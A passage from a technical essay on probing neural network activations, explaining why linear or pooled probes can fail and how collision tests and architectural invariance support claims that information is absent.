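The relationship between hertz and semitones is too close to linear to explain such a complete failure. For frequencies spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 Hz, the target range for the white noise, a straight line predicts hertz from semitones with an R² of 0.93. A linear probe that reads semitones with an R² of 0.97 should therefore be able to reach roughly 0.9 in hertz, and even one that always guessed the average would score about 0.

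Poor training is a likelier explanation. The optimiser changes each of the probe's parameters by about 0.001 per step. With 34,000 clips, the planned 100 passes through the training data amount to about 10,600 steps, so a parameter that started near zero could hardly grow beyond 11. That is far too small if the targets were left in hertz, with values in the thousands. The three lowest scores also come from the three smallest datasets, which had the fewest steps. One of the nonlinear probes, a kernel method, avoids the problem because it has an exact solution. Linear regression also has an exact solution, which an auditor should compute before describing a property as nonlinear.

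High correlation with high error is a useful warning sign. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) probed networks that predict how simulated scenes will change. A linear probe that predicted an agent's location from the features of the image encoder DINOv2 had a correlation of 0.977 with the true locations but a mean squared error of 1.888. For their own network, LeWorldModel, the correlation was similar (0.974), but the error was 0.052. The DINOv2 probe evidently had the locations in nearly the right order but on the wrong scale.

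LeWorldModel compresses each video frame into 192 numbers. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, a linear probe predicted the block's angle with a correlation of 0.902, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.990. The linear probe already reached 0.986 for the block's location. The model might plausibly encode the angle as a point on a circle, although a linear probe would reach only 0.78 on a plain circle with evenly spread angles, below the 0.902 observed.

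In a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, the nonlinear probe helped less. It raised the correlation for the speed of the arm's joints from 0.095 to 0.386, and for the horizontal rotation of the gripper from 0.124 to 0.213. With DINOv2 features, the same kind of probe reached 0.852 for speed and 0.917 for rotation, so the frames contained much more information about both properties. A single frame doesn't show movement, so the probe for speed presumably relied on a link between the arm's pose and its speed in these recordings. Maes and colleagues found some nonlinear information about speed in LeWorldModel, but most of the relevant information in the frames was either missing from the model or unreadable with their probe.

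### Questions that require a comparison

A linear probe cannot answer some questions, however the network stores its information. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models that solve arithmetic word problems in six steps of hidden vectors instead of written reasoning. In one test, they gave a probe the hidden state and a candidate number, and the probe had to predict whether that number appeared in the reference solution. They drew the wrong candidates from the solutions to other problems, so that right and wrong candidates had the same frequencies and chance accuracy was 50%.

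The linear probe scored 50.1% on both models. A nonlinear probe of the same state scored 68.3% on the model based on GPT-2 and 62.7% on the one based on Llama. A small transformer that processed a single state together with the candidate scored 74.8% and 75.5%, respectively. When the researchers blanked out the states or swapped them between problems, the transformer did no better than it could have from the answer options alone.

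A linear probe adds one contribution from the state to another from the candidate, and no such sum can test whether the two match. Suppose the solution contains either 5 or 7 and the candidate is either 5 or 7. The answer is "yes" when they are equal, which is the exclusive-or with its labels reversed. The linear probe would fail even if the state stored the number linearly, so its score of 50.1% is due to the question and isn't evidence about how the models store numbers. Training a separate linear probe for each number ("does the solution contain 5?") would directly test whether they store numbers linearly.

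Wang and colleagues also ran the nonlinear probe on artificial states that contained the numbers in linear form, and its accuracy on the membership questions was 98.2%. So the probe can make the comparison when the numbers are easy to read. Its much lower score on the real states suggests that they contain the numbers only partly, or in a form that is harder to read.

Giving the nonlinear probe all the hidden states so far, instead of only the current one, hardly helped. Its accuracy went from 68.3% to 68.4% on the GPT-2 model and from 62.7% to 60.3% on the other. The transformer gained 1.4 points on the first model and lost 1.3 on the second. The improvement over the linear probe came almost entirely from the more flexible function.

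### Fixed readouts and trained probes

A language model's own output layer is also a readout. In a method called the logit lens, researchers apply it to the vectors of an earlier layer to see which words it would predict from them. A variant, the tuned lens, first adjusts the vectors to look more like those of the last layer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared both methods with a nonlinear probe. The study is mainly about function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. It covers 12 word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 72 combinations in all. A lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the right answer was among its top ten words for at least 10% of the examples. The nonlinear probe also had to beat a control probe with shuffled answers by at least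 5 percentage points. The percentages in the table are for the example in each row.

| Simplest method that succeeded | Combinations | Example | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 | Plurals, Llama base | 70.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Tuned lens | 1 | First letter, Llama instruct | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 | First letter, Gemma instruct | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
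| None | 5 | Colour of an object, Mistral instruct | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |

Without the control, Nadaf would have counted four of the five unreadable combinations as readable. When the task was to name an object's typical colour, the nonlinear probe scored 82 to 88% on all six models, but the control scored 88 to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could include nearly all of them in its top ten without using the activations. But this also makes the score a poor test of whether the activations contain the colour. On Gemma's base model, the logit lens found the colour for 73% of the examples.

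In the five combinations where only the nonlinear probe could read the letter, the letter may still be encoded linearly. Nadaf did not train a linear probe, and both lenses depend on the directions that the model uses for its output. The tuned lens could rescale and shift each coordinate but could not rotate the vectors. Both lenses might therefore have missed a linear direction that the output layer doesn't use. Training a linear probe would test this and would take very little compute.

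The nonlinear probe was also sometimes weaker than the logit lens, scoring 5.6% on plurals where the logit lens scored 70.0%. This is probably because the test words were new, so most of their plurals had never been correct answers during the probe's training and its output layer couldn't learn them. The logit lens uses the model's own output layer, which can already produce every word. The first-letter results don't have this problem because first letters recur across words. When almost every question in a task has a different answer, the probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

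### More features than dimensions

Superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions, can also hide a feature from a linear probe. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate two claims that researchers often merge: that a network represents its concepts linearly, and that a linear probe can recover them. In their model, the activations are

y = Wz,

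where z lists how active each concept is and each column of W is the direction of one concept. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many different z give the same y. The concepts are recoverable only because few of them are active at once.

A linear probe can fail even with only three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose concept A adds (1, 1) to the activations, B adds (2, 0) and C adds (0, 2), and only one is active at a time. The point for A lies halfway between the points for B and C, so any linear score for A is the average of the scores for B and C. At least one of those scores must be as high as A's, so no linear probe can detect A without also giving a false positive on B or C. A quadratic probe can detect A, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Linear probes can still detect B and C.

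The number of dimensions needed grows much faster for linear recovery. With d concepts, of which k are active at once, nonlinear methods need about k ln(d/k) dimensions and linear ones about (k²/ln k) ln(d/k), leaving out constant factors. For a million concepts with 100 active, this gives

100 × 9.2 ≈ 920 and (10,000 / 4.6) × 9.2 ≈ 20,000.

A typical language model has vectors of 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two figures. The exact figures depend on the missing constants. They also apply to recovering all the concepts, so a linear probe may still work for many individual ones.

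Superposition can also make a successful linear probe unreliable. If C never occurs in the training data, a probe for A can use the second coordinate alone and make no mistakes. When C does occur, the probe gives it a higher score than A. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied a related case in which familiar concepts appeared in a new combination. The training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data paired the first with the third. A linear probe that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new one. A random split would not reveal this, because the same combinations would appear in both the training and test sets.

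They propose sparse inference instead. For each activation vector, an algorithm searches for a small set of concepts that reproduces it, by choosing the h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|,

where h is the estimate of z, each column of W has length 1, and λ sets the penalty for using more concepts. In the example, the algorithm can reproduce (1, 1) with 1.41 units of A or with one unit each of B and C. The penalty is proportional to 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the algorithm selects A.

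The method needs W, which is known in a simulation but not in a real network. With the correct W, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every scale tested, including in new combinations. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models, learn an estimate of W together with an encoder that computes h in a single step. They did much worse on new combinations.

Two versions of the paper explain the gap differently. In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute it to the one-step encoder and report that a fresh search for each input helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own W. In the other version, they find that the learned directions are badly wrong and that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. If so, sparse inference will be of limited use to auditors until someone finds a better way to learn W for many concepts.

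The results on real language models are encouraging but narrow. Of the methods that learn features without labels, only sparse inference with a learned W beat probes of the raw activations on Pythia-70M, a very small model. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. An auditor without a trustworthy W can still train a nonlinear probe on labelled examples, but should keep some combinations of features out of the training data to test whether the probe works on new ones.

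## Information lost by pooling or spread over many positions

A probe that reads one summary vector for a whole picture or text can fail in two ways. The information it needs may be in only a few positions, and averaging them with hundreds of others makes it hard to detect. Or the answer may depend on how two positions relate, such as whether a car is to the left of a tree, so no single position contains it. A probe that learns how much weight to give each position can recover information from a few positions, but detecting a relation requires a probe that can also compare positions.

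### How averaging dilutes a local signal

Suppose an encoder produces N patch vectors and a probe receives their average, z. Someone edits one small object in the picture, which changes M of the vectors and leaves the rest almost as they were. If Δxᵢ is the change at patch i, and d is the average change over the M edited patches, then

Δz = (1/N) Σᵢ Δxᵢ ≈ (M/N) d.

When an object changes M of N patches, averaging over all the patches multiplies the squared size of the change by (M/N)². In a grid of 24 by 24 patches, an object that covers 4 of the 576 patches moves the average by 4/576 = 1/144, or about 0.7%, of the change it makes in each patch it covers. The squared change shrinks to 1/20,736, or about 0.005%, of its original size.

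This would do no harm if nothing else in the picture varied, because a linear probe could simply multiply the average by 144. The harm comes from the other patches. Suppose every patch also varies from picture to picture in the direction of d, independently of the others and with variance σ². The average of all 576 patches then has a variance of σ²/576, while the average of the four edited patches has a variance of σ²/4. The ratios of squared signal to variance are

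- all patches: (|d|/144)² / (σ²/576) = |d|² / (36σ²)
- the four edited patches: |d|² / (σ²/4) = 4|d|² / σ²

Pooling therefore reduces the squared signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 144, or N/M in general. If |d| is three times σ, the edit moves the average of the four patches by 6 standard deviations, which a probe can easily detect. It moves the average of all patches by only half a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.64 if the variation is normal. The loss is larger when distant patches vary together, for example because one photograph is brighter than another. If all patches shift by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the variation at all, and the factor rises to 20,736.

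### A small target among other objects

Michalkiewicz and colleagues designed their study of small coloured shapes to distinguish missing information from information lost in pooling. Their main encoder, SigLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and produces 729 patch vectors. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, giving six possible labels. Some other objects shared its colour and others its shape, but only the target had both a target colour and a target shape.

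The attention probe had a single learned query and received no information about locations. The "oracle" probe averaged only the patches that overlapped the target, so it shows what a probe can read when given the target's location. The table gives paired accuracy, the share of pairs for which the probe got both answers right. For the shapes, a pair was a picture and an edited copy with a different label. For the photographs, it was two questions about the same picture.

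| What the probe read | Colour and shape | Shape only | Colours in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | – | – | 2.3% |
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Patches weighted by attention | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Patches at the target (oracle) | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Random guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

On the colour-and-shape task, each of these probes was at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone, so the pooled probes failed because of the clutter. Classifier capacity made little difference. With a linear classifier instead of the small network, the attention probe scored 94.1% and the average-pooling probe scored 2.8%. Two other encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, showed the same pattern.

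The 3.5% figure understates how much information the pooled vectors hold. On ordinary test pictures, the probe of the average was right 45 to 66% of the time, depending on the clutter, compared with 17% for guessing. The paired test is harder because the researchers swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which left the number of objects of each colour and shape unchanged. A probe that only counts colours and shapes therefore gives the same answer for both pictures and must get one of them wrong.

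The pooled probes seem to have relied on counts. The average-pooled probe's accuracy rose from 38% to 67% when the number of other objects with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell from 67% to 42% when the number with the other possible target shape increased from one to three. The attention probe's accuracy stayed above 97% throughout.

In the shape-only task, all objects were black, and the edit changed the target's shape without a compensating change elsewhere. The average then reached 58.9%, well above guessing, although the target was only half as large. The two tasks differ in several ways, but the result suggests that the drop to 3.5% comes not only from dilution but also from the swap, which cancels out in an average.

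### The nuisance-to-signal ratio

The same study also measures dilution directly on the vectors, without training a classifier on them. The researchers put every coordinate on a common scale, which gives a vector z̃ with D coordinates, and compute

signal = E‖z̃(edited) − z̃(original)‖² / D,

nuisance = E[Σⱼ Var(z̃ⱼ)] / D.

The signal comes from pairs in which an edit changes the label. The nuisance comes from groups of pictures with the same target but different objects around it. A nuisance-to-signal ratio above 1 means irrelevant objects move the vector more than the target does.

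| Other objects in the picture | Ratio, average | Accuracy, average | Ratio, attention | Accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 6.97 | 65.7% | 0.32 | 99.1% |
| 20–29 | 10.40 | 58.4% | 0.30 | 98.7% |
| 30–39 | 13.35 | 50.4% | 0.29 | 97.9% |
| 40 or more | 15.40 | 44.8% | 0.30 | 96.0% |

This is roughly what the derivation predicts. Each additional object adds variation to the average, while the attention probe gives most objects almost no weight. As the number of objects about triples, the ratio for the average slightly more than doubles.

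The ratio is more useful for explaining a probe's failure than for predicting it. In CLIP, the average had a lower ratio than the encoder's summary vector at every level of clutter (4.9 compared with 6.3 at the lowest), yet probe accuracy was also lower on the average (58% compared with 73%). The ratio counts all coordinates equally, whereas a probe can rely mostly on directions where the signal is strong and the nuisance weak.

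### Colours in photographs

The results for photographs are much weaker. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used pictures with two objects of the same kind in different colours and asked for the colour of each in turn, for example the animal above and then the animal below, with ten possible colours. The attention probe computed its query from the question, so it could attend to a different part of the picture each time. The pooled probes received the same picture vector for both questions.

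Attention raised paired accuracy from about 4% to 17%. It concentrated on the equivalent of about 5 of the 729 patches. But the oracle reached only 33%, or about 57% per question if errors on the two questions are independent. The researchers attribute this low ceiling to inaccurate boxes and colour labels, objects with several colours, and the requirement that both answers be right. That is plausible, but they did not measure how well people or a fine-tuned network would do with the same labels, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 67% is due to the labels and how much to the encoder.

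The gap between 17% and 33% also has more than one possible explanation. A probe has to compare the heights of two animals to find the upper one, but an attention probe with a single query scores each patch separately, so it can succeed only if the encoder has already marked one animal as the upper one. A small transformer probe lets patches exchange information, so it might close part of the gap without any change to the encoder.

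The paper is also inconsistent about what the oracle was given. The main text describes encoding the whole picture and averaging the patch vectors inside the object's box, but the appendix describes cutting out the box and stretching it to full size before encoding. If the appendix is right, the encoder received an enlarged object without its surroundings, and the 33% figure would not measure what the original patch vectors contained.

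### Small lesions in chest X-rays

Dilution matters in medicine because early signs of disease can be tiny. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, tested five image encoders, two of them built for medical images in general and one for radiology. Radiologists had drawn boxes around 1,462 lesions of three types in 3,543 X-rays. The typical calcification was 28 pixels wide in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and covered 0.07% of its area.

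The researchers trained linear probes on three readouts. Across the five encoders and three types of lesion, the AUC was 0.562 to 0.862 for the summary vector, 0.680 to 0.841 for the average of all patches, and 0.899 to 0.991 for the average of the patches inside the box. The average inside the box scored 0.119 to 0.387 higher than the summary vector.

For calcifications, lesion size had the effect that dilution predicts. With the summary vector, the AUC was 0.077 to 0.146 higher for large calcifications than for small ones. With the box, the difference was between −0.027 and 0.006. For nodules, size had no consistent effect with the summary vector, and there were too few masses to tell whether size mattered.

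The box may also have given the probe an unintended anatomical clue. The researchers compared the lesion boxes with random regions from X-rays without that type of lesion, and they describe matching the regions for area but not for location. Lesions occur in particular parts of the chest, so a probe could score well partly by distinguishing lung from shoulder or background. Muthyala and colleagues argue that other comparison regions would change the scores but not the gap between the readouts. That seems doubtful, because the summary vector is the same whichever region they choose, and only the probe of the box can use anatomical clues. Using comparison regions from the same part of the chest would settle whether these clues affect the gap.

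The paper's most striking numbers come from artificial disturbances and deserve less weight. The researchers blurred a 4-by-4-pixel square and trained probes to distinguish blurred X-rays from clean ones. Probes on the summary vectors had an AUC of 0.500, and probes on the patches at the blur had 0.994 to 1.000. But a network fine-tuned on the pixels around the blur reached only 0.685. An encoder can't add information to its input, so patch scores this far above 0.685 suggest that the probes detected something other than the blur.

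One possible explanation is how the paper pooled the clean images. It defines the local average for blurred images as the average over patches that overlap the blur, but does not say which patches it used for clean images. If it averaged over more patches for clean images, a probe could tell the two apart without detecting any blur. In a separate control at each encoder's own resolution, neither readout detected disturbances of 4 pixels. Reading local patches still helped with disturbances of 16 and 32 pixels, but less dramatically, with an AUC of 0.692 to 0.994 compared with 0.505 to 0.895 for the summary vector.

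### How much a summary vector retains

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in bits. "Binding" means knowing which features belong to the same object. A picture with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle, so only binding distinguishes them.

Each of their pictures contained 18 of 64 possible objects, made by combining 8 colours with 8 shapes, and was encoded with DINOv2-Large. The researchers trained one probe per object to predict whether it was present, given the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. By the chain rule of probability, the probes' log losses add up to the loss for the whole list. The list had an entropy of 39.9 bits on the test pictures, so probes with a total loss of 20.6 bits have recovered about 19.3 bits.

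| What the probe read | Type of probe | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | Four-layer network | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% |

Almost all of the linear probe's 5.7 bits were about which colours and shapes appeared in the picture. After subtracting that part, Huang and colleagues found that the linear probe had recovered only 0.3 bits about which colours went with which shapes, compared with 12.5 for the quadratic probe. So the summary vector does contain binding information, mostly in a form that requires multiplying activations together to read. A quadratic probe that built each object from one shared projection per colour and one per shape lost only 2.4 bits compared with the unrestricted version.

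The probe results show that the summary vector encodes at least 48.5% of the binding information. The paper concludes that it encodes less than half, but a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information. The four-layer network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and recovered only 1.5 more bits. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that there is little left to find. It is safer to compare the summary vector with the patches, which contain at least 36.8 bits. A user with only the summary vector and similar probes would miss nearly half of that.

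When an object was present, the patch with the highest attention weight was almost always on that object. The colour and shape were therefore available together at or near one position, and the probe mainly had to find that position.

### Several sounds at once

An attention probe with one query still compresses all positions into one vector, so every label has to share the same attention weights. This can be a problem when a recording contains several sounds. If a clip contains a loud engine and a faint bird, the weights that suit the engine may leave too little of the bird's signal to detect.

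Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, studied this problem with six audio encoders and 13 datasets. These encoders treat a sound as a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so a ten-second clip becomes a grid of 64 by 8 patches. Their probe learns a set of reference vectors, or prototypes, whose entries are all +1 or −1. For each prototype pⱼ, it finds the best match anywhere in the clip,

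sⱼ = maxᵢ cos(pⱼ, hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the vector at patch i and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A linear layer then turns all the match scores into predictions. Each label can therefore depend on different moments and frequencies.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since one matching patch produces the same score in a clip of 10 patches as in one of 512. But a longer clip is more likely to contain a chance match.

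The prototype probes clearly outperformed both linear probes of the summary vector and attention probes. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* concludes that researchers in this field have relied on fine-tuning partly because their probes pooled badly, not because the frozen encoders lacked the information. When several labels can apply at once, an attention probe's low score may therefore still be a pooling failure. An auditor can easily try using a separate query for each label.

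### When the answer lies in a relation

Pooling can completely remove information about where objects are in a picture. For example, one picture might have a car on the left and a tree on the right, and another might have the two swapped. If each patch vector describes only what its patch shows, both pictures produce the same vectors in a different order, so their averages and maximums are the same. An attention probe also gives the same output for both, because its weights depend on the vectors and not on their order. No classifier can then recover from the pooled output which object is on the left.

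Real patch vectors usually contain some trace of their location, so pooling rarely removes all of this information. How much survives depends on how the encoder stores it. Suppose the car is in column 3 and the tree is in column 9. If the encoder stores every object's column in the same coordinate, the two contribute 3 + 9 = 12 to the sum, and swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. If it uses one coordinate for the column of cars and another for the column of trees, both values survive pooling, and a linear probe can compare them.

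*SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such relations, built from realistic computer-generated scenes. The probe predicts whether one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another. In the easier version, the direction is defined from the camera's viewpoint. In the harder version, it is defined from the viewpoint of a third object in the scene, such as a person, so the answer depends on three locations. The benchmark excludes scenes in which the direction is within 15 degrees of a boundary between two answers.

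Kargin and colleagues report that the patch vectors hold most of the spatial information and that global pooling largely obscures it. They discuss, among other methods, probes with several queries, which can attend to each of two objects separately and pass both results to a classifier. A single query cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot compute the exclusive-or of bits at two distant positions.

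### Words that depend on their neighbours

A language model may already have combined much of the information from different positions before a probe reads anything. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, studied models that turn random noise into a sequence of vectors, one per token, and then convert the vectors into words. The ELF models do this conversion with a pass through the full network, which can use every position. Du and Ma replaced that pass with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that converts each position separately.

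The map produced the same word as the full decoder 97.17% of the time, and a new map trained for a second model, AURORA-LM, did so 95.74% of the time. The vector at one position was therefore enough for most words, because the earlier steps had already put the relevant context there.

The remaining 2.83% is about 28 words in every thousand, with numbers and rare words over-represented among them. The resulting ELF texts were less predictable to a separate language model, with a perplexity of about 26.3 compared with 24.7 for the full decoder. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so the difference is about 0.06 nats (0.09 bits) per token.

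Some of these errors mattered more than others. Du and Ma corrected exactly half of the errors in each text (rounded down) but varied which half. Compared with a random choice, correcting the rarest words first improved the evaluating model's loss by 0.0096 nats per token, while starting with the words the full decoder was least certain about worsened it by 0.0181. All the corrected texts agreed with the full decoder equally often, so the rate of agreement could not distinguish them. The same ordering appeared in AURORA-LM. The effects are small, and the loss measures how predictable the text is, not whether it is true. Still, an average over all words can hide a probe's failure on names or numbers, so auditors have reason to report its score separately for the cases that matter.

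To test whether the full decoder uses other positions, the researchers kept the vectors at eight positions fixed and disturbed the rest. The decoder changed its choice at 1.07 to 2.44% of the fixed positions, depending on the model and its settings. The affine map's choices cannot change in this test because it reads only the vector at the position it is decoding. A local version that also read the four preceding positions gave no reliable improvement. The information the affine map misses may lie further away or in later words, or extracting it may require a more complicated function.

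### Speed from successive time steps

Information can also be spread over time steps. A single frame doesn't show speed, for example, because speed is a relation between frames. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three networks that predict how simple mechanical systems evolve. One was LeWorldModel, which represents each frame with 192 numbers. For the version that learned from video, their probe read the vectors of three consecutive steps, or 576 numbers.

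In a task with a pole balanced on a moving cart, a probe for speed had 10% of the error of a control probe with shuffled targets. When the researchers retrained the network with one frame of context instead of three, the error rose to 130% of the control's, as expected if speed requires several frames. But retraining changes the network as well as the available context, and they report no comparison between one-step and three-step probes of the same network, so the result doesn't show how much the probe gained from its window.

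It also doesn't show that LeWorldModel computes speed. If the vectors contain only positions, a probe with a window can calculate the speed itself:

v ≈ (xₜ − xₜ₋₂) / (2Δt),

where x is the position and Δt the time between steps. This calculation magnifies errors. If the steps are 0.02 seconds apart and each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre, the speed has an error of about √2 / 0.04 = 35 millimetres per second. Small errors in position may therefore help to explain why the probes generally recovered speeds less accurately than positions.

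### What each probe's success shows

The first probe to succeed narrows down where the information lies, provided it also beats its controls.

| First probe to succeed | Where the information lies | What the success does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle region probe | In the region that someone pointed out | That a probe could find the region unaided |
| Local probe | Within one neighbourhood | That the network combined the neighbouring positions |
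| Attention probe | At positions that the probe can recognise from their own vectors | That one position is enough |
| Full global probe | In the positions taken together | That the network computed the property |

An oracle's success is convincing only if the choice of region doesn't reveal the label. In the pictures of coloured shapes, the target's location was random, so it revealed nothing about the target's colour. In the X-rays, location may have been informative. The auditor can check this by training a model to predict the label from the region's coordinates alone. If the oracle succeeds and the attention probe fails, the information is present but hard to locate.

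If a local probe succeeds where a one-position probe of similar size fails, the property depends on several nearby vectors. Speed in LeWorldModel may be an example. If the two probes do equally well, the network may already have gathered the context at each position, as happened for most words in Du and Ma's study.

When an attention probe beats a probe of the average with the same classifier, the gain comes from selecting patches instead of weighting them all equally. The auditor can then apply a one-position probe to the patch with the highest weight. If the score stays the same, that patch is sufficient, but if it falls, the attention probe was combining evidence from several patches. Deleting the top patch and retraining the probe shows whether other patches contain the same information.

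A full global probe, such as a small transformer, can compare positions, but it usually also has more capacity than an attention probe. To test which advantage matters, the auditor can give the attention probe a network similar in size to the transformer that processes each position separately before the aggregation. If this probe still fails while the transformer succeeds, the positions probably had to interact. The auditor can also replace the vectors of one of the two objects with those of a similar object at another location. If the property is a relation between the objects, the transformer's prediction should change to match the new arrangement, even though the other object's vectors are unchanged.

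## When every probe fails: what supports a claim of absence

An auditor cannot prove that information is absent from a network by showing that linear, local and global probes all score no better than their floors. The network could in principle store the information in a form that no practical probe can read.

### A scrambling that defeats every efficient probe

A one-way permutation is a function f that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, gives no two strings the same output, and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist, although nobody has proved it. Suppose a site holds f(X), where X is a string of n random bits from the input. Each output comes from only one string, so the activations determine X and carry all n bits of information about it.

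Let r be a second random string that selects some of the bits of X. The property Y is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the site held X, a probe that received r could compute Y in about n steps. By the Goldreich–Levin theorem, no efficient probe can predict Y from f(X) and r noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof is by contradiction. Anyone with a better probe could run it with many choices of r and combine the answers to reconstruct X, which would reverse f.

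*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) extends the argument to any efficient processing an auditor might do before the final readout. If an efficient encoder E pools, compresses or transforms the activations before an efficient decoder D answers, the combination D(E(f(X)), r) is still an efficient prediction of Y from f(X) and r, so the theorem rules it out too.

The result holds for long strings of random bits, and training is unlikely to produce such a function by accident. The network's later layers are also efficient computations, so they couldn't read Y from f(X) either. The exception is scrambling with a secret key, because a network whose weights contained the key could use information that an auditor with only the activations could not read.

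A claim of absence therefore needs other support. The table ranks the options, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture cannot respond to the property | No probe can detect a change in the property alone | Other features may correlate with the property |
| Inputs that differ only in the property give identical activations | No probe can separate those inputs | Other inputs may behave differently |
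| Probes of known sensitivity fail | Any signal of the tested kinds is weak | The signal may have another form |
| Probes of unknown sensitivity fail | Very little | Nearly everything |

### Architectures that cannot respond to the property

An architecture is invariant to a property if changing only that property never changes the activations. For example, a network that sets every recording to the same volume before processing it cannot respond to loudness. Similarly, in a left-to-right language model, the vector at one token cannot depend on later tokens.

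A probe may succeed on natural data even if the network is invariant to the property being probed. Shouting and whispering differ in more than volume, so a probe might guess the original loudness of speech from its other qualities. The auditor can say that the network doesn't register loudness itself, but not that its activations are independent of loudness.

An architecture can also limit a score without forcing it down to the floor. *An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers* (2026) compared ways of feeding four signals into a transformer. When each signal had its own weights, linear probes recovered all four almost perfectly from the encoder's output. When the encoder simply added the signals together, the R² for one of them was about 0.25. If the signals are independent and each has a variance of 1, their sum S has a variance of 4, and the best linear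 prediction of the first signal, X₁, is S/4. Its R² is

Cov(X₁, S)² / (Var(X₁) Var(S)) = 1² / (1 × 4) = 0.25.

If the signals also have the same distribution, S/4 is the average value of X₁ for a given S, so no nonlinear probe of S can do better. The audit calls the loss unrecoverable, which is right for a single time step. But if the signals changed at different speeds, a probe that read many steps might partly separate them.

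### Running a collision test

Without such a guarantee, the auditor can look for collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with identical activations. The auditor builds pairs that differ only in the property and compares their activations at the site, either bit by bit or by cryptographic hash. If the activations match, every probe gives both inputs the same output, so its accuracy on the pair is 50%. If a share κ of the pairs collide, no probe can exceed an accuracy of 1 − κ/2 over all pairs. For example, if 60% of pairs collide, the limit is 70%.

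Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built such pairs for models that answer questions about pictures. These models often shrink a picture before processing it, which can erase a difference. For example, if a program halves a row of pixels by averaging neighbours, values of 100 and 100 give the same result as 120 and 80. The widely used bicubic method has more complicated weights, but when it halves a picture, adding any multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1) to certain groups of four neighbouring pixels doesn't change the result. The researchers used this pattern to draw three marks in one picture and two in its partner, and the shrunken versions were identical.

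All 45 pairs built for three models collided, and none of the 147 controls did. In each of the 18 pairs compared, the model's decision scores were identical. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.9999 for facts that survived the shrinking and exactly 0.5 on colliding pairs.

These pairs show only that these particular marks never reached the models, not that the models cannot count marks. The method is also limited because, with bicubic shrinking, it worked only at whole-number ratios, which natural pictures rarely need. The researchers resized 200 benchmark pictures to suit the method and obtained 48 colliding pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of them.

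Similar activations are not enough to show that information is absent, because if a network has no random element, some probe can tell apart any two vectors that differ at all. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried 72 patterns rounded from an approximate solution, but none produced a collision because about 1% of the output values still differed.

Different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a language model, so an auditor should not expect collisions there. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and the closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) hashed last-token vectors from several models and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to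 4 bits, which leaves at most 16 possible values per activation, produced a modest number of collisions in the deepest layers.

### What numerical noise does to the test

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. As *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains, software may split up a sum differently depending on how many inputs it processes together, so the same input can produce slightly different activations in different batches. It found that batch size had little effect on activations at prompt positions. The effect on a model's output can be larger. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top token's probability had an average standard deviation of roughly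 0.002 to 0.006 across hardware and batch settings in a common 16-bit format.

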